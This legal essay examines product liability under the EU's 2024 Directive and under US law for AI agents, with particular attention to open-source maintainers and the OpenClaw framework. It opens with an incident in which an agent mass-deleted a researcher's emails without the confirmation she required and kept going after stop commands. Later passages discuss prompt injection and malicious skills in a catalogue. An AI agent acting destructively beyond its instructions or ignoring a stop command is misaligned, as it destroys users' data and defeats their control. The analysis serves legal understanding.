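Sometimes an agent harms only the person running it, whose only possible claim is then against whoever made the software. This happened to Summer Yue, an AI security researcher at Meta, in February 2026. According to ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher’s Emails*, Yue asked OpenClaw to go through her crowded inbox and suggest what to delete or archive, and told it to confirm before acting. Instead, it began deleting emails at high speed. It kept going after she sent stop commands from her phone, and she had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it.

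Yue called this a "rookie mistake". She had first tried the agent on other equipment, where it did well enough that she trusted it with her real inbox. In a negligence claim, a defendant would use her admission against her. It would matter less in a product liability claim, which depends on whether the product was safe enough. Nobody appears to have sued over the incident, and the EU's new rules came too late to apply to it. Suppose the same thing happens to a user in Munich in 2027, with an agent that a company first released that year. The company supplies the agent commercially, so the exemption for open-source software does not apply.

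### Software as a product

The 1985 rules did not mention software, and lawyers disagreed about whether a program with no physical form was a product. The new *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) settles this by listing software among products in Article 4(1). Recital 13 adds that AI systems are software and that the method of supply is irrelevant, so an agent counts whether it runs on a laptop or in the cloud. Courts use recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, to interpret its articles, but a recital cannot create a rule on its own.

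Recital 13 also excludes information, including "the mere source code of software". This exclusion is unlikely to help a company whose customers download a program to run it. Skills are harder to classify, because many consist mainly of written instructions for the model, which look like information but work like a program. The Directive does not define software. The German government's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) explains in its notes that this leaves the law open to future technical developments. A court could therefore treat instructions that an agent carries out as software, but no court has had to decide this.

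Under Article 4(10), a manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has someone else design or make it, or presents themselves as its maker by putting their name or trademark on it. A shop that sells computers with a ready-made agent under its own brand is therefore a manufacturer even if it wrote none of the code. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. Someone who downloads an agent directly from an American website may have no importer or representative to claim from.

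The focus on manufacturers reflects a principle that *Next Generation EU Product Liability* (Wagner, 2024) sums up as "liability follows control". In a self-driving car, the driver becomes a passenger and the manufacturer decides how the car behaves, so the manufacturer should pay for accidents. This reasoning fits a user-configured agent less well. In the Munich example, the company decided how the agent handles a stop command, but the user decided to give it access to the inbox.

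### How safe the agent had to be

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This test is objective because recital 30 refers to the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, so it makes no difference whether the Munich user was unusually trusting or suspicious. The test also concerns safety, not quality. An agent that files invoices in the wrong folder is a bad product but probably not a defective one. Deleting emails is different, because the Directive protects private data against destruction.

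A court must consider all the circumstances, including the nine listed in Article 7(2). One is how the manufacturer presents the product. If the company advertises an assistant that asks before it acts, people can expect it to ask. But the failure to stop would probably be the user's best evidence, because people expect a machine to stop when they press the stop button. If the agent passes a stop command to the model as one more message to interpret, when a few lines of ordinary code could have ended the task, a court could easily find the agent unsafe.

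The reason for the deletion may matter too. ForkLog gives no technical explanation in Yue's case. With any agent, a long task can involve more text than the model can take in at once, and the framework may then replace the earlier part with a summary. If the summary leaves out the instruction to confirm, the company has chosen a design in which safety instructions can disappear. If the model received the instruction but did not follow it, the company might blame the model. But Article 7(2)(d) takes into account the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with this one, so a framework that connects to many models has to be reasonably safe with the models its users are likely to choose.

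Article 7(2)(c) concerns a product's ability to learn or acquire new features after release. Agents acquire features when users add skills, and many keep notes on earlier tasks that affect how they handle later ones. Under Recital 32, if a product's design allows it to "develop unexpected behaviour", its manufacturer stays liable for damage that behaviour causes.

Read literally, this would make the maker of almost any agent liable for almost any unexpected harm the agent causes. A narrower reading is more convincing, because Article 10 still requires the claimant to prove a defect (with some help from presumptions), and a recital cannot remove that requirement. Under this reading, the company cannot escape liability just by saying that it never programmed the agent to delete emails and could not have predicted the deletion. But the user would still have to show that a reasonably safe agent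 would have limited the harm, for example by moving the emails to a bin from which she could recover them.

The company might also try the defence in Article 11(1)(e), which covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. After the publicity about Yue's inbox, it would struggle to argue in 2027 that nobody knew agents could delete emails without asking.

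Prompt injection is a harder case. Under recital 32, a cybersecurity weakness can make a product defective, and under Article 13(1) the company's liability is not reduced just because a criminal exploited the weakness. But even good models sometimes follow planted instructions, so the public may not be entitled to expect perfect resistance. It may still be entitled to expect an agent to limit the damage, for instance by checking with the user before following an emailed instruction to erase a thousand files.

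A product's safety is normally judged as of the date the manufacturer placed it on the market. If the manufacturer keeps control afterwards, the relevant date is when that control ends, and under Article 4(5) the ability to supply updates is enough for control. An agent that was acceptable in January could therefore be defective by June if the manufacturer has learned of a dangerous fault and not fixed it. Under Article 7(3), however, the release of a safer version in June does not by itself prove that the January version was defective. Recital 51 supports the manufacturer if it supplied a fix that the user never installed.

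### Careless permissions

The company's most obvious argument is that the user gave the agent too much access. Article 7(2)(b) requires a court to consider the "reasonably foreseeable use" of a product, which covers more than correct use. Recital 31 includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator losing concentration. Recital 46, on the rules of proof, includes use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour".

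Most careless permission-setting fits these descriptions. People leave default settings unchanged, give an agent full access to a mailbox because the setup page offers it, and, after dozens of approval requests, click "yes" without reading. A company that designs an agent for the public has to expect this behaviour.

A user who connects an email assistant to a hospital's infusion pumps would have trouble arguing that this was foreseeable use. The case is harder when a user switches off approval requests after reading a clear warning. The company must have foreseen this, since it provided the switch. But users who do so may no longer be entitled to expect approval requests, though they could still expect the stop command to work.

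According to recital 31, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. But the intended users matter under Article 7(2)(h), so a company could argue, as Steinberger did about OpenClaw, that it made the agent for people with technical knowledge. That argument would be weak if the company advertised the agent to the general public for everyday tasks such as planning a party.

Even if a court finds the agent defective, a user who set careless permissions may receive less compensation or none, because Article 13(2) of the Directive allows the court to consider the injured person's own fault. A bystander who was harmed by the same defect but never touched the settings would not normally face that reduction.

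### Which harms the Directive covers

Article 6 of the Directive covers only injury, property damage and the loss of private data, and only for natural persons, so proving a defect does not help a claimant whose loss falls outside these limits. Assuming that a defect caused the harm, the outcomes in six typical cases are as follows.

| What the agent does | Does the Directive cover it? | What could change the answer |
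|---|---|---|
| Turns off the heating at night, and an elderly man needs hospital treatment for hypothermia | Yes, as personal injury | The man's own fault could reduce the sum |
| Starts an oven with a tea towel inside, and the fire damages a neighbour's kitchen | Yes, as property damage | A company that owns the kitchen could not claim |
| Deletes a family's wedding photographs | Yes, as destruction of private data | A free backup might mean that there is no financial loss |
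| Deletes an inbox used for both work and private life | Not the emails used for work, and perhaps none of it | The user might be able to separate out purely private emails |
| Buys €1,200 of non-refundable flights to the wrong city | No, this is pure economic loss | Nothing in the Directive, though contract or negligence law might help |
| Sends someone's medical diagnosis to their colleagues | No, a privacy breach is not enough by itself | Medically recognised psychological harm would count as injury |

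The covered cases mostly involve agents that control physical equipment. Agents like OpenClaw often handle email, files, purchases and accounts, where many of the likely losses fall outside the Directive. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), companies that sell agents under their own brand will be liable without fault for injuries but not for lost money. The article gives the example of the bank JPMorgan, which leaves its agent's losses with the client.

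Lost money does count when it results from damage that the Directive covers. The man with hypothermia could claim for his medical bills, and the family could claim the cost of recovering its photographs. Under the German bill, the family could ask for the money needed to restore the data without having to let the manufacturer try to restore it. Small claims are also easier than before. The 1985 rules excluded the first €500 of property damage, but, as Wagner notes, the new Directive drops this threshold.

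The rules for mixed use are stricter for data than for property. Suppose a defective agent installs faulty firmware that permanently ruins a laptop its owner uses for both work and games. The Directive covers the laptop, because she did not use it exclusively for work. It does not cover a file on the laptop that she used even partly for work. The German government confirms both results in its notes. According to Recital 22, the stricter rule for data is meant to avoid too many lawsuits.

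The claim in Munich could fail even if the agent was plainly defective. If the user sometimes answered clients from the inbox, the company would argue that the whole inbox was professional data. She could reply that each email is separate and that nobody used her sister's messages for work. It is unclear from the text whether a court should look at the whole inbox or at each message. The second approach seems fairer, but it could mean sorting thousands of emails to recover a small sum. If her email provider could restore them all for free, she might have no financial loss under recital 20.

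Wagner criticises the exclusion of commercial property and sees no good reason to discriminate against businesses. The criticism is particularly strong for agents. If the same defect erases a student's essays and a self-employed architect's drawings, only the student can claim under the Directive, although the architect probably loses more and may be no better able to inspect the software.

### When the user becomes the manufacturer

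People who assemble their own agents might seem to be manufacturers. Article 4(10)(c) includes anyone who "develops, manufactures or produces a product for their own use", and a hobbyist who combines a framework, a model and six skills has arguably produced something new.

A private user nevertheless usually escapes liability as a manufacturer. Under Article 11(1)(a), manufacturers are not liable if they prove that they neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Article 4 limits both terms to commercial activity. Placing on the market means a product's first supply in the EU, and putting into service means its first use if nobody has already placed it on the market. Someone who runs an agent at home to organise family photographs has done neither. If the agent wipes a visiting cousin's phone, the cousin would have to show that the user was careless to hold the user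 liable.

A business has less protection. Suppose a campsite builds an agent from freely available parts to run the heaters in its cabins, and a defect makes a heater burn a guest. If nobody had placed the combined agent on the market, the campsite's first use of it could count as putting it into service. The guest could then claim compensation from the campsite, as the manufacturer, without proving carelessness. It is uncertain whether choosing parts and settings amounts to developing or producing a product. The campsite would probably meet that test if it wrote a program to connect the agent to the heaters, but probably not if it only ticked boxes in a menu.

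A user can also become a manufacturer by altering an existing product. Article 8(2) applies to anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available on the market or puts it into service. Product safety rules determine what "substantially" means. Where they set no threshold, Article 4(18) has two requirements:

1. The change alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment.
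2. The change creates a new hazard, alters the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

Adding a calendar skill would not normally count as a substantial modification, because the framework's purpose includes running skills. Rewriting the code so that an email assistant can open a building's doors without approval might. A hobbyist who makes this change but uses the agent only at home does not become its manufacturer, because she has not supplied or used it commercially. If she starts selling it to landlords for €10 a month, she does. She could then avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part her changes did not affect.

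### Old software, new updates and late countries

The Directive covers products launched after 9 December 2026, and Article 21 keeps the 1985 rules for those launched before that date. Read literally, neither set of rules covers a product launched on 9 December. The German bill closes this gap by applying the old law to products launched through 8 December.

Software makes the date rule harder to apply. EU product law generally treats each unit separately, so two toasters of the same model can have different dates. But the Directive does not specify whether a copy of a 2026 program that someone downloads in 2027 is a new product or the same one.

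Updates can also change which rules apply. Under recital 40, if an update substantially modifies a product, the modified product counts as made available on the market or put into service when the modification takes place. Suppose a company released an email agent in October 2026. If a January 2027 update corrects a spelling mistake in a menu, the agent stays under the old rules. If a March update lets the agent make payments and unlock doors, the new rules probably apply to the modified agent from March, unless the company foresaw the change in its initial risk assessment.

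Product Law Perspective, a law-firm blog, describes a broader exception, in which a later "substantial modification or update" can bring an older product under the Directive. But Recital 40 covers only updates that make a substantial modification. A claimant could still argue that software is itself a product, so a 2027 update is a new product even if it changes little. The text does not clearly rule this out. The argument could matter for OpenClaw, because version 2.0 came out in August 2026 and many users will have installed later updates.

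Each member state has to turn the Directive into national law by 9 December. Germany's parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). It passed the law that month, and the new rules apply from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria is late. The consultation on its draft ended on 12 November, but as of 4 December parliament still had no government bill (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

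Because of the delay, an Austrian injured by a new agent in January could not rely on the Directive alone against a private company. A directive does not by itself impose duties on private parties. Austrian courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as possible, and the injured person might be able to claim against the state for its delay. When Austria passes its law, it will have little freedom over the content, since Article 3 generally prevents countries from adopting stricter or more lenient rules.

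### Software in American product law

American claimants must first address whether software is a product, a question the EU has already answered. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary of the law, defines a product as tangible property distributed commercially, and includes other things if they are distributed and used in a similar way. Courts have been reluctant to treat ideas as products. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit rejected a product liability claim by two people who became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, because the information in the book was not a product.

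In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had become attached to one of its characters. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, allowed most of the case to continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as a failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about ideas or expression in the conversations.

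The decision carries limited weight. It came at an early stage, when a judge assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true, and other courts do not have to follow it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Other families have made similar claims. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in California after his suicide, alleging defective design and failure to warn, among other things.

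Conway's distinction should help people harmed by agents. A chatbot usually does harm through what it writes, which raises difficult questions about free speech. Yue's complaint would be that the agent deleted her emails and did not stop when told to, and neither claim depends on ideas the agent expressed.

To prove a design defect under the *Restatement*, Yue would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. Some states, including California, also let claimants argue in suitable cases that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Yue could propose a design in which ordinary code blocks deletions until the user confirms them and handles stop commands without involving the model. Neither feature seems expensive. If the software already offered an enforced approval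 setting, the maintainers could reply that she should have used it instead of relying on a chat instruction. They would then dispute whether the setting should have been on by default.

A claim for failure to warn would be weaker. Yue would need to show that a reasonable warning would have prevented the loss, but she studies AI security and already knew enough to test the agent elsewhere and tell it to ask before acting. A warning is unlikely to have changed what she did. A retired teacher who had never used an agent would have a stronger claim.

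Both theories face another obstacle when the software is free. Strict product liability in the US generally applies only to those in the business of selling or distributing products, and it is unclear when that includes a project that gives its code away. Yue could sue for negligence instead, but she would still have to persuade a court that deleted emails are damaged property and not just an economic loss.

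## When open-source code is exempt and what its maintainers still owe

EU law settles most of what American law leaves unclear about free software. Article 2(2) of the Product Liability Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course of a commercial activity". If the user in Munich had downloaded her agent from a hobby project instead of a company, she would have no claim under the Directive, however bad the defect was. She would have to show that the maintainers were careless, and courts have decided very little about how careful people must be when they give software away.

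### What counts as a commercial activity

Software does not qualify for the exemption just because it is free. Under Article 4(7), a supply can be commercial "whether in return for payment or free of charge", and recital 26 gives the example of products that a company hands out in a sponsoring campaign. A phone maker that gives away an agent to attract customers is therefore acting commercially.

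Recital 14 lists several activities that are not commercial in themselves. Writing code for an open-source project does not put a product on the market. Neither does publishing the code on an open repository such as GitHub, unless the publisher does so as part of a business. This makes sense because otherwise every draft that developers shared on a repository while working together could count as a product launch. Supply by a non-profit organisation is also non-commercial in principle.

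The Directive applies if the software is supplied in exchange for a price, or for personal data that the supplier uses for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A free agent could probably collect reports of failed connections to calendar apps without losing the exemption, because these help to make it compatible. If its supplier required users to provide their chat histories to train a new model, the supply would be commercial even though nobody paid.

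The phrase "developed or supplied" is ambiguous. Suppose a company's employees write a framework in working hours and a charity gives it away. On a literal reading, the charity's non-commercial supply is enough for the exemption, even though the development was commercial. The last sentence of recital 14 supports this reading, since it refers only to how the software was supplied. It is also unclear who must prove that the exemption applies. Article 11(1)(a) requires a manufacturer to prove that it did not place the product on the market. But Article 2(2) limits the scope of the whole Directive, and a court might expect claimants to show that the law they rely on covers their case. The burden of proof could decide some lawsuits, because an injured person cannot see a project's accounts.

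The exemption probably changes less than its wording suggests, because the main distinction is between commercial and non-commercial activity, whatever the licence. A hobbyist who gives away a program without sharing its source code also has a defence under Article 11, because they have not placed it on the market.

### Is source code a product?

Recital 13 seems to give maintainers a second way to avoid liability, because it excludes "mere source code" as information. Source code is the text that programmers write. In some languages a separate tool turns this text into a program, but in others, such as Python, the computer runs the text more or less directly, so one file is both the source code and the program.

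Whether Recital 13 excludes source code should depend on what people do with the code. If it excluded all source code, Article 2(2) would have little left to exempt, because open-source software is by definition software whose source code is public. The recital also describes software as able to cause damage "through its execution". Code printed in a textbook is information, but the same code becomes software when somebody publishes it for others to install and run. A maintainer who releases a working agent therefore needs the exemption in Article 2(2). Recital 13 is more useful to an author whose code somebody else reads, copies and turns into a different program.

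### From a hobby to a business

The Directive gives few examples of commercial activity. The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, which sets security rules for digital products, explains the same idea at greater length. The Commission added guidance with 67 practical examples in July 2026, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). The guidance does not bind courts, and it concerns security duties rather than compensation. But both laws use the standard vocabulary of EU product law, so a judge would probably want a good reason to give the same words a different meaning.

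Suppose Inês, a student in Lisbon, writes a framework for photo-sorting agents and publishes it under the MIT licence, and a bug in it deletes the family pictures of a man in Porto. As long as the project is a hobby, he has no claim under the Directive, even if Inês spends a lot of money on it. Fortune (2026) reported that Steinberger was losing up to $10,000 a month on OpenClaw's server while it was still a hobby. Spending like this with no plan to earn it back suggests that a project is not a business.

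Inês then adds a donation link. The Directive does not mention donations, but Recital 15 of the Cyber Resilience Act treats donations above a project's costs as a possible sign of commercial activity, unless the project accepts them without intending to make a profit. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidance, a donation link does not show an intention to profit even if the donations exceed the costs. But if Inês gives the update that fixes the deletion bug only to people who donate €5 a month, the donation works like a price and she is selling updates.

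Next, a camera maker starts paying Inês €2,000 a month because its engineers use the framework. Under Recital 18 of the Act, how developers finance their work does not determine whether a project is commercial, and a manufacturer's money or code does not by itself make it so. It would be different if the camera maker paid her to make the framework send users' photographs to its paid cloud storage by default, because she would then be earning money by steering users to another product.

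She later hands the project to a non-profit foundation and joins an AI company, but she still approves the project's releases. The foundation can rely on recital 14 of the Directive. The Cyber Resilience Act adds the condition that the organisation must use all earnings after costs for non-profit purposes. Her salary is another way of financing development, so it should not matter on its own. But a court might ask whether the foundation or her employer really supplies the software.

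The outcome is clearer if somebody sells a hosted version for €10 a month. The Directive covers software that runs on a supplier's servers, so the man in Porto could claim if he had lost his photographs there. Kilo's *OpenClaw founder to OpenAI...now what?* describes a real example, KiloClaw, the company's hosted version of OpenClaw. A company that sells such a service under its own name probably counts as its manufacturer.

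People who download the free version might still have no claim, even if it contains the same bug. Under the Commission's guidance, a free "community version" does not count as on the market just because the same supplier sells an almost identical paid one. A court applying the Directive might be less willing to treat the two versions separately if the free one mainly serves to attract paying customers.

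Finally, a company builds the framework into a digital photo frame and sells it for €150. Under recital 15 of the Directive, the company is liable for defects in the free code, and the code's original developers are not. The company can test the code before selling the frame and include the cost of insurance in the price. Microsoft is in a similar position with Scout, a workplace agent that uses OpenClaw technology. NVIDIA's security package NemoClaw is a harder case because it is open-source. But the guidance also treats free software as commercial if it monetises other products, and NVIDIA sells the chips that run AI models. A claimant would have to show that NemoClaw helps sell those chips.

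### Where OpenClaw probably falls

OpenClaw probably qualifies for the exemption currently. A non-profit foundation funded by donors and sponsors gives the code away. The University of Michigan is the largest donor, according to OpenClaw. Red Hat, which sells business services around open-source software, announced its sponsorship in September (Watt, 2026, *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*). Red Hat also has a team working on OpenClaw, and the Chinese technology company Tencent has added full-time maintainers. Under the reasoning of the Cyber Resilience Act, none of this support makes the project commercial.

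Steinberger's job at OpenAI is the weak point in OpenClaw's claim to the exemption. OpenClaw's users need a model and OpenAI sells models, so a claimant could argue that OpenAI helps give away the framework to sell more of them. OpenAI's donations would not be enough to prove this. But according to Orrick, the guidance places responsibility for open-source software on whoever publishes it and has primary control over its development, releases and distribution. If the evidence showed that OpenAI's managers decided what went into each release, a court might treat OpenAI, rather than the foundation, as the manufacturer.

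The public evidence mostly suggests that OpenClaw is independent of OpenAI. The foundation employs its own engineers and wants every model provider to be able to connect to OpenClaw, and OpenAI has committed to keeping the project independent. Still, internal messages could show whose interests Steinberger's technical decisions served.

The foundation could also lose the exemption by charging for ready-made installers, taking a commission on paid skills, or accepting money from a model provider to make its model the default. OpenSSF, an industry body for open-source security, explains that under the Cyber Resilience Act, an organisation that starts to monetise its software becomes a manufacturer from then on, but not for earlier versions. If courts took the same approach to the Directive, a first commercial release would not expose the foundation to claims over earlier releases.

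### How the exemptions differ

A project exempt under the Directive may still have duties under other EU laws. The AI Act alone contains three exemptions for open-source work.

| Provision | What open-source suppliers avoid | Where the exemption stops |
|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive, Art. 2(2) | Strict liability for defects | Development or supply in the course of a commercial activity |
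| Cyber Resilience Act | The full duties of a manufacturer | Monetised software; some organisations also have lighter duties as "stewards" |
| AI Act, Art. 2(12) | The Act as a whole, for AI systems under a free licence | High-risk systems, prohibited practices and systems with transparency duties |
| AI Act, Art. 25(4) | A written agreement with the provider of a high-risk system that uses their tool or component | General-purpose AI models |
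| AI Act, Art. 53(2) | Technical documentation for authorities and for companies that build on an open model | Models with systemic risk; copyright duties and a summary of training content remain for all |

The AI Act's general exemption depends heavily on what a system does. A volunteer's agent that sorts holiday photographs may be exempt, while one that ranks job applicants could be high-risk. Recital 103 also denies the benefits of open-source status to components that their suppliers monetise.

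The same income can also make a maintainer commercial under one law but not another. Suppose a project gives away its agent and sells optional support contracts at a profit. Recital 103 of the AI Act lists paid technical support as a form of monetisation. Recital 15 of the Cyber Resilience Act also mentions support priced above what it costs to provide, but the Commission's guidance says that merely offering separate support does not put the software on the market. The Product Liability Directive does not mention support.

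Conversely, a company that runs an agent entirely on its own servers can be strictly liable under the Directive, even though Orrick notes that the Cyber Resilience Act does not normally cover software that users only access remotely.

### What a steward has to do

The Cyber Resilience Act also creates a role for organisations that support open-source software without selling it. An "open-source software steward" is a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to specific open-source products intended for commercial activities and ensures their viability. Because a steward must be a legal person, Inês could not be one as an individual, though her foundation could.

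It is unclear who decides whether software is "intended for commercial activities". CPANSec, a security group for the Perl programming language, asked the Commission whether maintainers do. Recital 19 gives part of the answer. The intention can exist when manufacturers regularly contribute to, or help fund, a component they build into their own products. OpenClaw seems to meet this description, since Microsoft builds on the code and contributes to it. The OpenClaw Foundation is therefore probably a steward, but EU authorities might have difficulty enforcing the rules against an American organisation.

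A steward must write a security policy that encourages secure development and the proper handling of vulnerabilities. It must cooperate with the authorities and give them the policy if they give reasons for requesting it. If it takes part in development, it must also report vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting. It must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. A steward must also report severe security incidents that affect the systems it provides for developers.

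Manufacturers have had to make such reports since 11 September 2026. Stewards appear to have until 11 December 2027, when most of the Act's other duties also start. *Art. 24 CRA*, from the law firm Hannes Snellman's online edition of the rules, gives that date for the article on stewards' duties.

These duties are light. The European Commission says stewards do not face administrative fines, although authorities can require them to correct failures. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner says developers of non-commercial software do not have to fix vulnerabilities. Manufacturers must normally handle them for at least five years.

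The Act does not give injured people a right to compensation from a steward, but its rules could help them prove carelessness. If a steward promises in its policy to examine urgent reports within two days and then ignores one for three months, a claimant could use the policy as evidence of what the steward itself thought reasonable.

### Whether volunteers owe strangers a duty of care

Article 2(4)(b) of the Directive does not affect claims on other grounds, including negligence, but a claimant in negligence must first show that the maintainer owed them a duty of care. No court appears to have held a volunteer liable to a stranger for an ordinary bug in open-source code.

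Working for free does not remove the duty of care. In *Glanzer v. Shepard*, a New York case from 1922, Judge Benjamin Cardozo described it as old law that someone who chooses to act must act carefully, even without pay. American law also generally requires reasonable care from anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, people who supply dangerous things, including those who give them away, must warn about dangers they know of. These rules developed around physical objects and services, so a claimant would have to persuade a court to extend them to downloaded code.

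The kind of harm may matter more than whether the software was free. If Inês's framework controlled ovens and a bug started a fire, an American court could easily find that she owed a duty to the neighbours. If the agent instead paid the wrong supplier, the usual rule against claims for pure economic loss would probably defeat the case.

German law has a similar structure. The main negligence provision, section 823(1) of the Civil Code, covers harm to health, property and certain other rights, but not purely financial loss. Courts expect people who create a source of danger to take reasonable precautions. Donors are liable to the recipient of a gift only for intent and gross negligence, and lawyers debate whether free software counts as a gift. If it does, a bystander could have a better claim than a user, because the bystander received no gift.

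The US Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 also shields volunteers of non-profit organisations from liability for ordinary negligence in their work for the organisation. It does not cover gross negligence or recklessness, and it does not protect the organisation itself. Because OpenClaw is now a US non-profit, the Act could protect its volunteer maintainers, but not its paid staff. Someone who runs a hobby project alone has no organisation to volunteer for, so may have less protection than a volunteer at a well-funded foundation.

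Open-source developers might have a duty to write code for users who lose access to their assets, but English law has not settled the question. Tulip Trading, a company linked to the computer scientist Craig Wright, said hackers had cut off its access to bitcoin worth billions of dollars and argued that the developers of the open-source bitcoin software had to write code to restore it. The High Court dismissed the claim in 2022 because it saw no realistic argument for such a duty. The Court of Appeal disagreed in 2023 and held that the issue should go to trial, partly because the developers arguably controlled the software on which owners depended. The case ended without a trial.

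### Unsafe defaults and known flaws

If a court accepts that maintainers owe a duty, their default settings are an obvious place to look for carelessness. OpenClaw runs commands without ordinary prompts unless the user chooses otherwise. This default may cost a single user little. But at OpenClaw's claimed rate of 4.5 million new installations a week, if the default cost one new user in 100,000 an average of €200, each week's new users would lose €9,000 in total.

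That does not prove the default is careless, because Learned Hand's formula also includes the time that millions of users would spend answering prompts. A claimant would do better to propose a narrower precaution, such as a prompt only before the agent deletes many files or pays someone new. This would take users much less time and still prevent many serious losses.

The maintainers would reply that they documented the default and that users can change it. This is a good answer to a security engineer who understood the risk, but a weaker one to a bystander, who never had access to the settings, or to the beginners the foundation welcomes.

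Leaving a known flaw unfixed raises a different problem, because the law is usually slower to punish inaction than harmful actions. Suppose someone shows Inês that her framework sometimes deletes files outside the folder the user selected, but she has exams and doesn't fix it for two months. A court would be reluctant to order a volunteer to keep working, and fewer people would start projects if they could never safely abandon them.

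A maintainer who still offers a dangerous version for download could take a minute to write "may delete other files, do not use" at the top of the page, or could remove the download. A duty to warn or withdraw is therefore much easier to justify than a duty to repair. Expectations should be higher for maintainers with more resources. A foundation with paid engineers could reasonably have to fix the bug quickly, especially if it keeps encouraging new people to install the software.

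### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Running a skill catalogue creates its own risks, because strangers can use it to reach people who trust the project. In early February, the security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found that 341 of them, about 12%, were malicious. Of these, 335 seemed to belong to a single campaign. Many of the malicious skills tried to install programs that steal passwords and cryptocurrency. By 16 February the catalogue had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious ones had risen to 824. Some of these pretended to be security scanners.

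Snyk, another security company, scanned 3,984 skills and confirmed that 76 (about 2%) were malicious. It found at least one critical security problem in 534 (13.4%). The companies' totals differ partly because they looked at different sets of skills and used different definitions. A skill can also be dangerous because an honest author made a mistake. All these companies sell security products, so they benefit from publicity about threats, but even the lowest count is high for a catalogue whose entries can control people's computers.

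ClawHub responded by adding automatic scans and blocking skills they identified as malicious. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied the catalogue between February and May and still found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. After Unit 42 reported the skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the associated accounts. In June, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would also help with screening.

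One of the five skills offered financial advice and steered users to products through referral links. The skill was free, but referral links normally earn their owner a commission, so publishing it was probably a commercial activity. Users still could not claim under the Directive for money lost on a bad investment, because the Directive does not cover pure economic loss.

Since victims will rarely find the people who publish malicious skills, they might instead sue whoever runs ClawHub. The operator seems unlikely to face strict liability while the catalogue is non-commercial. Under Recital 20 of the Cyber Resilience Act, hosting software on an open repository does not by itself make it available on the market. Even a commercial distributor can normally avoid liability under the Directive by identifying, within a month of the injured person's request, either its own supplier or a manufacturer,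 importer or other responsible supplier in the EU.

ClawHub's liability in negligence depends largely on when it knew about the problem. Before the first reports, its operators might have argued that they did not expect an attack on this scale, although criminals had used other software catalogues in the same way. After Koi sent them its list, they could no longer argue that. But checking 10,700 skills by hand, at half an hour each, would take 5,350 hours, or roughly three years for one full-time employee. Automatic scanning combined with human checks of suspicious entries is a more realistic standard, and ClawHub has moved in that direction.

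The most damaging evidence against ClawHub is a skill that JFrog, another security company, had publicly exposed in March. According to Unit 42, the skill was still available in mid-May and had an overall "Pass" on its audit page. ClawHub's staff may not have read JFrog's warning, but a careful operator of a catalogue with known malware problems would probably follow reports about it.

Laws that protect online platforms could defeat many of these claims. In the EU, the Digital Services Act protects hosts from liability for illegal material that other people upload, as long as they remove it promptly once they know about it. A host does not lose this protection by voluntarily scanning for such material. In the US, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of other people's content. In *Diep v. Apple* (2024), the Ninth Circuit relied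 on section 230 to reject a negligence claim by people who had lost cryptocurrency through a fake app from Apple's App Store.

The same court did not extend the protection to claims about Apple's own statements on the safety of its store, although those claims failed for other reasons. This could matter for ClawHub because a "Pass" label is its own statement. A user who installed a malicious skill because of the label would have a stronger argument than one who ignored it. Some users may never see the label because, according to the United Nations University, an agent with ClawHub enabled can search for skills and add them automatically. These users' claim would be about the framework's design, since a safer design could require their approval before the agent installs a stranger's code.

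### The case for the exemption and its cost

The main argument for protecting maintainers is that they cannot manage liability as a business can. Inês earns nothing from downloads, so she cannot raise her price to cover the risk or pay for insurance out of revenue. She does not know who uses her code or what they connect it to. Even a lawsuit she wins could cost more than she earns in a year, so she might sensibly stop publishing. That would hurt many others who use open-source code. About 73% of German companies use open-source components, but only about half of those help to develop them, according to the Gesellschaft für Informatik (2026), Germany's computer science society.

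The exemption also encourages companies to support projects. If a sponsor's money made a project count as commercial, maintainers might refuse it and have less time to fix security problems. In *OSI welcomes the European Union’s “Tech Sovereignty” package*, the Open Source Initiative similarly wants voluntary security attestations under the Cyber Resilience Act to bring projects funding, not just more work.

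The people harmed may have had no part in making or using the agent. If an agent destroys a neighbour's photographs, the neighbour's loss is the same whether or not somebody paid for the code. Recital 15 of the Directive handles this well when a company sells the code in a product, because the neighbour can sue the company. But when users download a free framework and assemble the agent themselves, there may be no such company. The neighbour must then prove that the user or the maintainers were careless, and may get nothing if everybody behaved reasonably.

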